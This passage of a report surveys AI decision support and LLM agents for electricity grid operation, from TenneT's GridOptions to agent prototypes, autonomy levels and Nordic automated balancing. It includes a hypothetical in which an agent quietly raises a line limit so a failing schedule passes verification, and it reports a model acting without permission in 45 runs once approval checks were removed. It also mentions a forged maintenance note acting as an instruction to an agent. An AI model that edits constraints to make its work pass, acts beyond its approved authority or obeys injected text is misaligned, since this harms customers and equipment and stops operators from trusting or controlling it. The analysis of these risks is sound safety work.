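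These plans assumed an accurate forecast. To test the effect of forecast errors, the team made rerouting-only plans for the original scenarios and applied them to four changed ones. In two, all wind output was 10 per cent higher or lower. In the other two, it was 25 per cent higher in one half of the grid and 25 per cent lower in the other. More than three-quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a small share made it much worse than doing nothing, with overloads that the team calls potentially disastrous.

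That small share matters more to a control room than the average does. A recommender could test each proposal against several possible forecasts and drop those that are too sensitive to forecast errors. Fuxjäger and colleagues suggest a check of this kind. The check would protect only against the forecast errors that someone thought to include.

Grid2Op's data are also cleaner than a control room's. *A Pioneering Roadmap for ML-Driven Algorithmic Advancements in Electrical Networks* recommends starting with such synthetic data because developers can then tell a badly framed problem from a data problem. Real data are often noisy, incomplete or missing, and the roadmap warns that a method that worked in simulation may have to go back to an early stage of research. In its survey of about 110 experts, 48 per cent said machine learning was already used to forecast demand and local generation,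 but only 6 per cent said it was used for operations processes and 5 per cent for unplanned emergencies.

### GridOptions

GridOptions is a recommender that has been deployed in a control room. Staff from TenneT, the French software company Artelys and Delft University of Technology introduced it in a 2024 paper. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in the control room of a transmission system operator. TenneT's Jan Viebahn co-wrote both papers, so this is partly the developers' own claim.

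The tool works on forecasts for the rest of the day and the next day, and recommends switching actions that would prevent congestion. It looks for plans that do well on several objectives at once. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, a later paper from TenneT and Artelys, use four objectives based on the criteria that system operators apply:

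- the highest line load under the N-1 rule
- topological depth, or roughly how far the plan departs from the grid's usual layout
- the number of switching actions
- the time the grid spends away from its usual layout

Such a search rarely produces one best plan. Suppose plan A leaves the most heavily loaded line at 98 per cent of its limit with one switching action, and plan B leaves it at 90 per cent with four. Neither is better on both counts. The software can discard plan C, which leaves the line at 99 per cent with three actions, because it is worse than A on both. The remaining plans form a Pareto front, and the operator chooses among them by judging whether a larger safety margin justifies the extra switching that day.

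Groeneveld and colleagues developed two ways to find these plans. One lists every possibility within a defined set, so it cannot miss any of them. The other is an evolutionary method, which repeatedly alters and combines the better plans and keeps the improvements. It can cover a larger set but may miss the best plan.

The keywords of the 2024 paper by Viebahn and colleagues include "DC load flow", which suggests that GridOptions uses the DC approximation to test its many candidate plans quickly. If so, an operator would need a full calculation to check whether a plan causes voltage problems.

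The benefit of GridOptions has not yet been measured. This would require data on how often operators follow its advice and how much redispatch this saves. Koster's qualitative study of TenneT's control room in 2025 measured neither. Koster describes the tool as at an early stage of development and says that operators compare its options with their own judgement. Its deployment does show that TenneT was willing to give its staff a recommender.

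### An overload that nobody forecast

Koster watched eight operators over two half-shifts and talked with four of them. In one case, the load on a line or transformer rose to 110 per cent. The operator prepared a backup plan but did not act yet. Koster reports that operators may temporarily accept up to 120 per cent when measuring against the N-1 limit, which could explain the delay. The forecast showed no congestion at that point on the grid.

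Alarms sounded at 120 per cent. The operator devised two ways to reroute the power and tested both in the control room's simulation software, but neither solved the problem. Redispatch would take too long, and forcing a power station to shut down was too risky. The operator then found that isolating part of the grid would remove the overload but break the N-1 rule. He accepted this as a temporary measure and ordered the switching.

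With the overload gone, he arranged for two producers to cut their output enough to offset the 50 MW surplus. He learned only afterward that the cause was a generating facility that had declared an output of 0 MW but was producing 70 MW.

A recommender working from live measurements could have tested many more than two rerouting options. But GridOptions relies on the same forecasting software that had missed the congestion, so it would probably have had no overload to solve. A recommender that discards every action violating the N-1 rule would also have discarded the one the operator chose. A better design would keep such actions on the list for when nothing else can work in time, and show clearly what protection the grid would lose.

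### From advice to joint work

In 2020, RTE proposed an assistant with a broader role. Marot and colleagues observed that operators mostly looked for solutions by hand, then checked them in a simulator, while monitoring dozens of screens. The assistant would use one interface that sorts information by task and shows recommendations only where a decision is needed, an arrangement they call hypervision. It would also plan ahead, because a switch moves quickly but a power station may need hours to start.

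Under RTE's proposal, the operator still decides which action to take. Marot and colleagues argue that only people can reasonably provide the coordination, accountability and explanations that a critical system requires today. They define an assistant as something that should develop the operator's skills, and they warn that staff could come to rely too heavily on persuasive advice. Their paper presents a design and reports no trial.

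AI4REALNET, a European research project on electricity, rail and air traffic that includes RTE and TenneT, has adopted this idea. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe its framework, in which the software advises the operator and the operator's feedback changes later advice. An operator might ask what would happen if a certain substation stayed as it is. The software might show the operator that they tend to choose redispatch where rerouting would have worked.

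The framework also favours showing evidence for and against several options over presenting one answer to accept or reject. Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that GridOptions already does this, and that it makes operators less likely to trust the tool too much or too little. Koster still classes GridOptions as one-way, because operators could compare its plans but not direct the search.

Koster's design would let operators direct the search. Suppose congestion is likely this afternoon, and most of the good plans split the same substation. The operator keeps that split and asks for a new search at a second substation. If two areas are still overloaded, the operator directs the next search at those. The software retests the resulting staged plan whenever the forecast changes and alerts the operator if the plan is no longer enough. In an emergency, the operator could limit the search to one region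 and five minutes.

The China Electric Power Research Institute has proposed a similar division of work. *Framework and Key Technologies of Human-machine Hybrid-augmented Intelligence System* (Fan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) separates an inner loop of automatic protection and control, with little operator involvement, from an outer loop in which people and AI make decisions together. This paper, too, proposes a system but does not test it.

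Two specialists reviewed Koster's design in one-hour sessions, and both considered it feasible. One was a control-room researcher from TenneT, and the other was the lead engineer of the optimisation tool on which the design is based. No working operator evaluated it. Staff shortages made that impractical, and many of the tools the design assumes did not yet exist.

The engineer doubted, however, that operators need so much control over the search. He thought the software should ideally do the whole job once somebody has set the right constraints. Westerbeck and colleagues' work partly supports this view, since operators have one less fault to catch each time a reason for refusal becomes a constraint. The unforecast overload is evidence against it, because the overload was caused by a false declaration, which no constraint on switching would have revealed. A trial could settle part of the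 disagreement by giving operators the same past cases with and without control over the search, and comparing how long they take, how much redispatch they order and how long the grid stays in breach of the N-1 rule.

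## Could AI agents run the operating loop themselves?

A recommender such as GridOptions works on a problem that someone has already set, so it could not have discovered the false declaration that caused the overload TenneT's control room faced. An operating agent starts from a goal, such as keeping an area within its limits this afternoon. With the right data, it could detect an unexpected flow, compare nearby power stations' declarations with their meter readings, and work out whether to fix the problem with a new switching plan or a phone call to the producer.

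Agents run in a loop, which *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) divides into four steps. The agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts by calling other software or issuing a command, and updates its memory, then starts again. Nobody knows in advance how many rounds a task will take. To find out whether a grid would survive the loss of a line, an agent may need one calculation, or a dozen if the first shows an overload that needs a remedy. Each round builds on the one before, so errors can accumulate.

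The agent's tools determine what it can do in the "act" step. Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, distinguish read tools, which fetch or calculate something, from write tools, which change something, such as a schedule or the position of a switch. An agent with only read tools can investigate a problem on its own but cannot change anything on the grid.

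### Two prototypes and a harder test

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The user types a request, such as finding the cheapest dispatch and then identifying the lines whose loss would do the most harm. One language-model agent plans the work and passes it to two others, one for dispatch and one for line failures. Conventional solvers do the calculations. A shared memory holds the latest solution and a log of changes, so the agents can reuse results that are still valid.

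The tests used standard research grids with 14 to 300 buses (a bus is a connection point, roughly a substation). On the 118-bus grid, GridMind solved the dispatch problem every time with each of six language models. For the five most critical lines, five of the models gave the same list and reported a worst overload of 137 per cent. GPT-5 Mini listed four of those lines and one different line, and reported 165 per cent. The different line probably caused the higher figure, so the other five models may have missed the worst overload. Jin and colleagues had no reference answer for this task. A conventional program that simulates every line failure and sorts the results would have supplied one, at least for overloads.

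A sample log from the 118-bus grid shows a different kind of error. The solver reported success and the software rated the solution's convergence as good, although generation was 373.6 MW short of the 4,242 MW demand. GridMind is designed to check automatically that supply and demand balance, but in this log the language model flagged the gap and advised the user to check the inputs. GridMind can change demand in its grid model and recalculate, but it has no tool for acting on a real grid.

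*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Toronto, plans and carries out remedies without a person approving the result, though only in simulation. Its planner can open or close switches, use batteries or cut customers' demand, in that order of preference. A second agent applies the plan to a copy of the grid model, and a third recalculates the flows. If the plan has made matters worse, the software undoes it and the planner tries again.

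The test grids were a 30-bus transmission grid and two distribution networks, which carry power from the transmission grid to customers. The hardest case had 29 voltage and overload problems at once. Four language models solved every case, the fastest in under six seconds on average. The two smallest models solved 63 and 44 per cent of cases. The weaker one almost never cut demand, which may explain its failures in cases that only a demand cut could solve.

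This was easier than control-room work in two ways. Grid-Agent could choose where to place batteries, whereas an operator can use only those already connected. A case also counted as solved once voltages, line loads and connections were back within limits, with no check against the N-1 rule. Zhang, Saber and colleagues call the work exploratory and have not yet compared Grid-Agent with standard optimisation software.

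A third system, GridDebugAgent, did much worse on different cases. Rojas and colleagues gave it 39 cases, 13 on each of three grids, including some in which the power-flow calculation had no solution to start from. It fully repaired 17:

| Test grid | Cases fully repaired | Violations before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 8 of 13 | 48 → 8 |
| 30 buses | 6 of 13 | 128 → 67 |
| 57 buses | 3 of 13 | 321 → 162 |

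The average number of tool calls rose from 13 on the smallest grid to 42.5 on the largest, where the agent often ran out of permitted rounds. The agent used GPT-4o, an older model, and a newer one might do better. But large transmission grids have thousands of buses, and Zhang, Saber and colleagues also expect that a single planning agent could not handle a grid that size. AgentiGrid, the subject of *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning* (2026), does more in each round by running many simulations in parallel.

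None of these systems has run a live grid, but the US Department of Energy is funding research into the idea. Its July 2026 awards include a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for distribution networks, according to POWER magazine. The research institute EPRI will develop it.

### Seven segments of work

In *A-CPES* (short for "agentic AI in cyber-physical energy systems"), Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the fullest proposal for handing the whole loop to an agent. They argue that wind and solar power speed up the operator's decision cycle faster than the number of licensed operators can grow, though they give no staffing data. They divide the cycle into seven segments. The right-hand column below applies each segment to an invented case in which wind output has fallen below forecast and the rest of the day's schedule needs to change.

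| Segment | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C1: accept a goal | Ties an instruction in ordinary words to procedures and market rules | "Cover the shortfall cheaply and keep to the N-1 rule" |
| C2: gather information | Reads measurements, outage plans, weather and market data | Finds that a line is out for maintenance until 4 pm |
| C3: pose the problem | Decides what to solve, and what to do if there is no solution | Chooses which generators may move and which limits apply |
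| C4: run the tools | Combines solvers, simulators and forecasts | Calculates a schedule and simulates failures |
| C5: carry out | Turns the solution into ordered steps and corrects errors | Raises one power station before lowering another |
| C6: negotiate and delegate | Arranges capacity with other control centres, companies and customers | Asks a battery owner for 30 MW |
| C7: remember | Keeps experience for later cycles | Notes that the battery responded slowly |

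Existing dispatch software may use an AI forecast as one of its inputs, at a point its engineers chose. In A-CPES, the agent decides when to call the dispatch software and with what inputs. Zhang, Sun and colleagues predict eight kinds of failure from this arrangement. For example, a forged sentence in a maintenance note could act as an instruction to the agent (C2). A switching plan could end in a state that satisfies the N-1 rule but overload a line along the way (C5). Several agents sharing a grid could also promise the same reserve to two parties.

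### Where the loop closes

A-CPES also specifies where the loop "closes", meaning where the agent's output takes effect with no person in between. There are five possibilities:

| Mode | Where the output takes effect | Typical time scale | The person's part | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-I: observation | Nowhere | Any | Reads the results | Analysis only |
| M-II: advisory | In the dispatch organisation, as advice | Hours to days | Passes or stops every cycle | Day-ahead plans, outage scheduling |
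| M-III: "approval" | In the models and plans | Minutes to hours | Checks samples | Rescheduling during the day |
| M-IV: envelope | On the equipment | Seconds to minutes | Sets limits and responds if the agent reaches them | Voltage control, battery schedules |
| M-V: negotiation | In the market, as a commitment | The market's settlement cycle | Audits afterwards | Groups of small power sources that trade as one |

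The agent has no role in protection or in the first response to a frequency change, where equipment must behave exactly as engineers have tested. Zhang, Sun and colleagues choose a mode by asking how much information the decision needs from different sources, how hard an error would be to undo, and how long a person has to react.

The main example is rescheduling every fifteen minutes, which produces 48 schedules in a twelve-hour shift. Under M-II, the operator has to understand and act on each schedule before the next arrives. If each takes ten minutes, that fills two-thirds of the shift, and the operator also has outages, alarms and phone calls to deal with. Under M-III, the operator might check one schedule in six, or check only how the agent set up each problem. Fully checking one in six would take 80 minutes and leave 40 schedules unchecked. Under M-IV, the operator sets limits in advance.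 For example, the agent might be allowed to move up to 200 MW as long as no line would exceed 95 per cent of its limit after any single failure. The operator would then have no schedules to review on a quiet shift.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues choose M-III for this task. They consider M-II too slow, and M-IV excessive because a case with no solution raises the question of who has authority to do what. They call M-III "approval closure", which is misleading because if a schedule takes effect unchecked, the operator can at most override it.

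### How much autonomy, and on what evidence

Each closing mode can run at a looser or tighter setting, and A-CPES describes this with six levels. A0 means no agent. At each higher level the organisation authorises something more:

| Level | What the organisation authorises | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| A1: read-only | The data the agent may read | Every item has a labelled source, and staff can replay the agent's work |
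| A2: advisory | The kinds of problem it may pose | Staff can explain why they accepted or rejected its advice |
| A3: bounded orchestration | The limits it may relax when posing a problem, without carrying out the result | In rare conditions, it relaxes the physically least important limits |
| A4: bounded loop | A range within which it may act, and a cap on what it may promise others | Every step stays within limits, and no promises conflict |
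| A5: supervised | All of the above | Staff have taken over successfully in drills across rare conditions |

Scales like this are common, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operated undersea equipment. A-CPES differs by treating the level as a setting, like the threshold on a protection relay. Engineers have to test the setting again whenever the agent's tools or memory change, because the agent in use is no longer the one they tested. A long record of uneventful running doesn't justify a higher level, since the agent would be needed most in conditions the record doesn't cover. A4 and A5 also require regular drills without the agent. Even A5 is not full automation, because staff must remain able to take over.

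The labels A1 to A5 can mislead because *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) also uses them, but to measure how much accountability an organisation accepts for an agent, regardless of what the agent can do. The paper predicts that most real uses will stay between A1 and A3.

### Must the loop be handed over whole?

Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue that companies would waste the agent by starting with only one or two segments, as many would prefer to do. Without C1, a person still has to turn the goal into a formal problem. Without C3, the agent gathers evidence it cannot use and becomes "an expensive dashboard". Without C5, it stops at a plan and leaves the operator to work out a safe order of steps. Without C7, it starts from nothing every fifteen minutes.

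These arguments show that a partial agent does less, but not that it does too little to be worth having, and there is some evidence that it can be useful. Etingov and Biswas (2026), in *Skill-Based AI Agents for Power-System Studies*, connected agents at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to PSS®E, a widely used commercial grid simulator. Given one request in ordinary words, an agent loaded a test model of the Texas grid, simulated a short circuit lasting 0.3 seconds, and saved the voltage and frequency at ten generators. It did the set-up work that an engineer would otherwise do by hand, though it did no switching or negotiating. This was a planning study, and Etingov and Biswas did not repeat the runs systematically, so the agent's reliability remains unclear.

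*From Natural Language to Solver-Ready Power System Optimization* (2025) describes an even smaller handover. A language model turns a written description into an optimisation problem, and a conventional solver solves it. Another layer checks for omissions, such as a missing reserve requirement. This handover is roughly C3 with some of C4.

The case for handing over the whole loop is stronger in real-time operation, where the operator can become the bottleneck. Suppose rescheduling takes an operator 15 minutes: 3 to define the problem, 5 to gather information, 2 to run the calculation, and 5 to put the steps in order and issue them. An agent that does everything except the last part cuts the operator's work to 5 minutes. But if the company then reschedules every 5 minutes, the operator is fully occupied again, and only handing over the last part would help. Whether a partial agent is enough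 therefore depends on how often the company reschedules.

The A-CPES levels are also hard to reconcile with the claim. Zhang, Sun and colleagues say that all seven segments run in every mode and a person acts only as a gate. Yet at A3 the agent is allowed to pose a problem but not to carry out the result. Someone then has to issue the steps, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues cite that burden as the reason to include C5. If the dispatch software issues the steps automatically instead, unchecked schedules reach the generators without anyone's approval. A simulator trial could test the claim by having operators work the same shift with a partial agent and with a complete one, at both fifteen-minute and five-minute cycles.

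### Agents that organise and solvers that calculate

Rojas and colleagues give the agent a narrower role. In their design, the language model interprets the request, chooses the tools and explains the result. A trusted solver does every calculation, and a verification gate decides whether the result may reach the operator. For each condition i, the gate calculates an error rᵢ, such as the amount by which a line exceeds its limit or a number in the answer differs from the solver's output. The answer passes only if

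rᵢ ≤ εᵢ for every i

where εᵢ is the permitted tolerance. If any condition fails and a limited number of retries doesn't help, the system reports the failure and does not repair the answer silently.

They keep language models away from the arithmetic because the models did it badly in tests. Three models calculated the flows on a 118-bus grid without a solver and were wrong by an average of 54 to 99 MW per line. With a solver, the average error was below 0.003 MW.

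Some designs also fix much of the workflow. Etingov and Biswas limit their agents to 21 approved simulator functions and give them written procedures that set the order of steps and require them to report missing data instead of improvising. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) enforces similar limits in software, on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. The model can only choose approved tools and their settings, within a maximum number of steps. Any tool with side effects needs an operator's approval, and each approval covers one use of one tool with one set of settings. When the researchers removed this software layer, the same model went ahead without permission in all 45 runs that called for approval. By contrast, *Grid-Mind* (2026), a system for studying new grid connections that is unrelated to GridMind,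 lets the model plan the workflow and uses fixed rules only as guardrails.

A-CPES also relies on solvers, so the disagreement is about who decides which problem the solver is given. In a fixed workflow, engineers decide beforehand which limits apply and what happens if the calculation fails. This makes the system easier to test, but the operator has to handle every case that no procedure covers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues expect such cases to become routine as renewable generation grows, and they want the agent to handle them. That requires giving the agent some power to change the problem, which creates a risk that a verification gate may not catch.

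### When no solution exists

In the earlier example, the N-1 rule limits the city's two 1,000 MW lines to 1,000 MW in total. Power stations in the city can supply another 250 MW. If demand reaches 1,300 MW one evening, the city is 50 MW short, so the solver reports that no solution exists.

An operator has several options, each of which needs approval from someone with the authority to give it. Large customers might use less power in return for payment, or the owner of the lines might allow a higher limit for a short time. The operator might also accept a temporary breach of the N-1 rule or, as a last resort, disconnect customers.

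An agent trying to find a workable schedule has the simpler option of changing the limit in the problem from 1,000 to 1,050 MW and running the solver again.

| | Original problem | After the agent's change | Next cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 1,300 MW | 1,300 MW | 1,330 MW |
| Needed over the two lines | 1,050 MW | 1,050 MW | 1,080 MW |
| Limit in the software | 1,000 MW | 1,050 MW | 1,080 MW |
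| Result | No solution | Passes | Passes |
| Load on the remaining line if one fails, against the real limit | 105% | 105% | 108% |

The solver's arithmetic is correct throughout. The verification gate subtracts the limit from the flow after a failure, gets 1,050 − 1,050 = 0, and passes the schedule. With the real limit, it would have found a 50 MW overload. Fifteen minutes later, the agent starts from the saved problem, where 1,050 MW is now the normal limit, and raises the limit again. If it also records in its memory that this worked, it could begin using the higher limit routinely without anyone having approved it. The operator sees a valid schedule and no alarm until a line fails and the other one overloads.

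The recommenders described earlier cannot make this mistake, because they aren't permitted to change limits. They may propose a bad plan, but the check still tests it against the original limit and exposes the problem. The TenneT operator who broke the N-1 rule did so knowingly and temporarily, and the limit stayed the same.

In other settings, loosening limits until a problem can be solved is a legitimate technique. *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data* (2026) describes software that does this automatically in steps, removing line limits entirely in the last step. The software builds research models from public map data, so a calculation may fail only because an estimated value was wrong. In a control room, limits usually protect real equipment and customers.

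Requiring approval for actions would not necessarily prevent the failure, because editing a number in a study does nothing to the grid. The operator would be asked only later, to approve a schedule that appears to satisfy every limit. Zhang, Sun and colleagues therefore propose an independent check on the problem itself, before the solver runs. In practice, the official limits could sit in a database that the agent can read but not change, and the software could compare every problem and result with them. In the example, the operator would then see that the schedule depends on a limit 50 MW above the official one.

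The system operator could also authorise the agent beforehand to relax some limits. For example, if the lines' owner allows 1,050 MW for twenty minutes after a failure, and the operator has a way to remove the excess within that time, the agent could use the higher limit under those conditions only. These authorisations cover only the situations that someone foresaw. In any other case, the agent has to stop and hand the problem to the operator, who may by then have only a few minutes of the cycle left.

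## What happens when many AI systems act on one grid?

Each agent described so far had a test grid to itself. On a real grid, a system operator's software shares lines and reserves with the software of neighbouring system operators, power stations, battery owners and large customers. Even when each system does its own job well, their combined actions can do harm.

When many AI systems react to the same signal, they can overcorrect. Suppose a grid is 50 MW short and the price of electricity jumps. Forty battery owners each have an agent that sells when the price is high, and each battery can deliver 5 MW. If all forty respond, they supply 200 MW and turn the shortage into a surplus of 150 MW. The price then collapses, all forty stop, and the shortage returns. An operator choosing by hand would have called on ten batteries, which is enough to cover the 50 MW.

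Systems can also undo each other's work. Suppose one program cuts a power station's output by 80 MW to relieve an overloaded line. Another program, which keeps supply equal to demand, detects an 80 MW shortage and buys the cheapest replacement. If the replacement comes from another station that feeds the same line, the overload returns.

### A battery promised twice

Two systems can also count on the same resource. Suppose an agent working for the system operator reserves a 100 MW battery from 6 to 7 pm, and another agent, working for a local network company, reserves the same battery for the same hour. Both agents correctly confirmed that the battery was charged and working. The two companies' records now show a total of 200 MW of reserve, but the battery can supply only 100 MW.

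Nothing looks wrong until the companies need the power. If a 180 MW power station fails at 6.20 pm, the 200 MW of recorded reserve should cover the loss with 20 MW to spare. But the battery delivers only 100 MW, so the grid is 80 MW short.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues, who proposed handing the whole operating loop to an agent, predict this failure because such agents choose their partners as they go. Engineers therefore can't check all the possible deals for conflicts beforehand. The remedy they propose is a shared register, modelled on the registers that already exist for reserve capacity. Every promise has to refer to a specific physical quantity that no other promise uses. For each resource and each moment, this amounts to the rule:

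sum of all promises ≤ power the resource can deliver

The register accepts the first promise of 100 MW. It rejects the second because that would bring the total to 200 MW, so the local company's agent has to look for capacity elsewhere. The rule also covers other forms of energy, because the same capacity at a plant that produces both heat and electricity might have been promised in two markets.

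Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe the register only briefly and have not tested it. A working version would need to check for free capacity and record the promise in a single step, or two agents could both find the same 100 MW free. It would also need to track stored energy. If the battery holds 100 megawatt-hours, it can't deliver 100 MW from 6 to 7 pm and again from 7 to 8 pm without recharging, even though neither promise exceeds its power limit. The register also fails if some buyers don't use it.

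### RAND's simulations

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, simulates a grid on which more and more companies adopt AI. The companies are electricity generators and load aggregators, which manage the consumption of many customers. RAND's popular account calls these companies "grid operators", but none of them runs a control room.

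Each company decides how much to produce or consume, and its payoff falls if total supply and demand don't match. In simplified form, the researchers measured the performance of the whole grid as

score = benefit from consumption − cost of generation − λ × mismatch between supply and demand

where λ is large enough that no company can ignore a mismatch. At each step, the program picks one company at random to change its plan, unless a simulated communication fault has cut it off. The company chooses an option with a probability proportional to exp(T × payoff), where T is a fixed number. The best option is therefore the most likely, but bad ones remain possible. If T × payoff is 3 lower for one option than for another, the company chooses it about 5 per cent as often.

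The researchers tested four advantages that AI might bring: a wider range of options, faster decisions, more reliable communications, and better odds of choosing the best option. They tested each advantage with seven patterns of adoption, from one generator and one aggregator up to twelve of each, including cases in which only one type of company adopted AI. They ran each combination 50 times for 1,000 steps, a total of 1,400 runs excluding the baseline model.

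Only giving companies with AI a wider range of options caused a decline. In those runs, they could consider any level of output or consumption, while the other companies could consider only levels close to their current one.

| Companies able to consider every option | Score at the end |
|---|---|
| None | About −970,000 |
| One generator and one aggregator | About −15,000 on average |
| Three of each | About −16,000 on average |
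| Six, ten or twelve of each | Near 0 in some runs, but others slipped towards about −4,500,000 |

A small amount of AI therefore helped the grid, but a large amount made it unstable. More runs became unstable as adoption grew, though Tapia and colleagues show this in graphs and don't report how many. The score is in the model's own units, so the drop can't be converted into money or hours of blackout.

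Their explanation is that companies with a wide range of options make larger mistakes. If a generator with AI makes a rare bad choice and changes its output by 300 MW, and the other companies can each move by only 20 MW, it takes fifteen correct moves to offset the change. Any of those companies may also choose badly, but the next company can correct a 20 MW mistake. The companies without AI therefore acted as a buffer.

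The result depends on large moves combined with occasional errors, so human traders willing to make large changes would have the same effect in this model. The model has no lines that can overload and no system operator that can step in. Tapia and colleagues acknowledge that a central authority might restore the higher score by coordinating several companies at once.

The higher score also may not be a fair standard. The model comes from a 2020 paper by Wang and colleagues, whose results the RAND team could not fully reproduce. Both teams found the stable state near −4,500,000, but only the RAND team also found a state near 0. The lower state may be where this game normally settles.

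The working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, recommends human oversight or limits on what AI may do. Its simulations included limits but not human oversight. The table shows that restricting every company gave a stable result, but a worse one than leaving a few unrestricted.

### Automatic balancing in the Nordic countries

AI agents do not yet run live grids, so the nearest field evidence comes from simpler automation. In March 2025 the system operators of Norway, Sweden, Finland and Denmark automated how they choose among offers to supply a reserve called mFRR. Producers and customers offer, for a price, to change their output or consumption within 12.5 minutes. The software is a fixed-rule optimisation program, not AI, although some of the forecasts it uses may come from machine learning.

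Operators used to choose reserve offers by hand, guided mainly by the frequency of the whole grid. They also continuously judged how much spare capacity the lines had, according to Statnett's *Analyse av prisspikre i mFRR EAM og aktuelle tiltak* (2026), the Norwegian system operator's analysis of the first year of automated selection. Now each company's software forecasts the shortage or surplus in each price area every 15 minutes and orders reserve to cover it. A shared program, Nordic Libra, selects the cheapest offers that fit within line capacities fixed beforehand.

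Frequency has been more stable since the change. Fingrid's *Main grid transmission reliability rate excellent in 2025* (2026) reports that it was outside its normal range for about 5,100 minutes in 2025, against a Nordic target of no more than 10,000. Fingrid, the Finnish system operator, attributes the improvement partly to the market changes and partly to new batteries. Statnett's *Procurement of automatic Frequency Restoration Reserve (aFRR)* (2025) explains that the four companies had also bought extra automatic reserve for the launch, so automation may account for only part of the improvement.

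On 9 March, five days after the launch, the program used too low a figure for the capacity of the connection between one Swedish and one Danish area. It activated more offers than necessary in three areas of Sweden and Denmark, and the price fell to −€10,000 per megawatt-hour, as Svenska kraftnät's *Incorrect price in the mFRR Energy Activation Market on March 9th* reports. A rerun gave a price of −€500, according to Shinde (2025), in *15 minute resolution in power markets*.

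Two weeks later the price reached −€10,000 again in much of Sweden. At such a price, producers with unplanned surplus power have to pay for it. In Montel News' podcast *A Nordic balancing act* (2025), the reporter Elias Huuhtanen describes a small Swedish producer that lost half a month's revenue because its wind forecast was wrong by two metres per second when prices were extreme.

Statnett counted 95 quarter-hours with prices above €1,000 in Norway between 4 March 2025 and 1 March 2026, or about 0.3 per cent of the total. It found several contributing causes, which often overlapped:

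| Contributing cause | Share of the 95 quarter-hours |
|---|---|
| Too little spare line capacity or too few moderately priced offers | All |
| Imbalance larger than the reserve planned for normal conditions | 54% |
| Statnett's model expected too many voluntary offers | 43% |
| Congestion with all lines in service | 20% |
| Order more than 50 MW too large | 13% |
| Equipment failures or lines out of service | 10% |

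The congestion cases resemble the earlier example of two programs undoing each other's work. When Statnett lowered generation to relieve a line, it had to buy more balancing power elsewhere. It could also withdraw offers that would overload a line, but then it had fewer offers to choose from. In spring 2026 Statnett began testing a process that runs after Nordic Libra has made its selection and handles congestion and any further balancing together.

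Automation was not the only change, as an earlier reform had left less line capacity for balancing. Energiforsk's *The impact of EU balancing rules on the electricity market* (2026) attributes the sharper price spikes in Sweden to congestion combined with the move to balancing each area separately. Prices might also have been higher with human operators working under those conditions.

Nordic Balancing Model's *Shadow Operation of the new nordic mFRR energy activation market* (2024) describes an internal trial that the four companies ran before the launch, with automatic processes at each company. But Kia Marie Jerichau, a vice president at the Danish system operator Energinet, told Montel News that market participants later behaved and set prices differently from what the trial had shown. A trial can test how programs respond to known offers, but participants change their offers once real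 money is at stake.

### Putting judgement back into the rules

Matthew Creese of the Norwegian energy company Aneo said the system needed no net balancing about 30 per cent of the time before automation, but that by autumn 2025 it was balancing almost 99 per cent of the time. An operator could leave a small imbalance alone, but the software ordered enough to cover the whole forecast, whatever the price. Jerichau said a person was no longer always at the computer to notice when a result made no sense.

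Statnett has since written some of that discretion into the rules. From April 2026, its software no longer required the last 30 MW of an order to be filled, or the last 40 MW in the far north, if the price would reach €1,000. From May, it ordered nothing when the forecast imbalance was close to zero, so that generators would start and stop less often. Statnett reports that the April change has already lowered some prices considerably.

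People also still step in directly. The Nordic Operations Development Group's *Nordic Balancing Philosophy* (2025) explains that operators can withdraw offers from the automatic selection and activate reserves between the scheduled runs. *Change to the price determination principle in the mFRR energy market* reports that system operators have left selected offers unused more often than expected because the grid's needs had changed since the selection.

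Fingrid's *Significant surplus in Finland's electricity system during the night* describes a night when Finland had so much surplus power that, between 2 and 3.30 am, Fingrid used every available offer to reduce it. Fingrid then arranged additional trades with Svenska kraftnät, the Swedish system operator. Some interventions affected only prices, which Svenska kraftnät corrected by hand when it considered this necessary.

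If a company loses its connection to Nordic Libra, a local program takes over the selection and repeats the previous quarter-hour's exchanges with other areas. Balancing continues, but these exchanges may no longer suit the grid. This fallback contributed to 2 per cent of Statnett's price spikes. Statnett's fallback plan also includes fully manual balancing.

### What one control room can see

A Nordic operator can see the grid's frequency, the imbalance in the company's own areas, spare line capacity, available reserves and the results from Nordic Libra. But each company makes its own forecasts of demand and wind, which can differ. In June 2025 the companies had no shared software for activating reserves between scheduled runs. Each normally used offers from its own country, and operators arranged any extra exchange by telephone.

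A control room has even less information about private companies' software. It can measure a battery's output, but not whether the owner has made a promise to another buyer. When forty batteries start at once, the operator can see the jump in power but not the price at which each agent will stop. Market participants who adjust their output in response to expected prices already cause some of the Nordic imbalances, according to the Nordic Operations Development Group.

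A system's failure to act is harder to notice. Statnett sends the signal for a faster, automatic reserve on behalf of all the Nordic areas. From 15 November 2025, providers in Finland delivered exceptionally little of this reserve. Five days later, Fingrid (2025) announced that, according to a preliminary investigation, Finland had been allocated none of the Nordic signal. The signal was missing again for all of 29 March 2026, this time because of a communication failure between system operators, according to Fingrid's *Exceptional Nordic activation in the aFRR energy market* (2026).

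An operator who sees only Finland's data can mistake a missing signal for a period when little balancing is needed. Activation is low in both cases, and reserves in other countries may keep the shared frequency normal. To tell the two apart, the control room has to compare the signal it received with the one that should have been sent.

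## How will the number and work of operators change?

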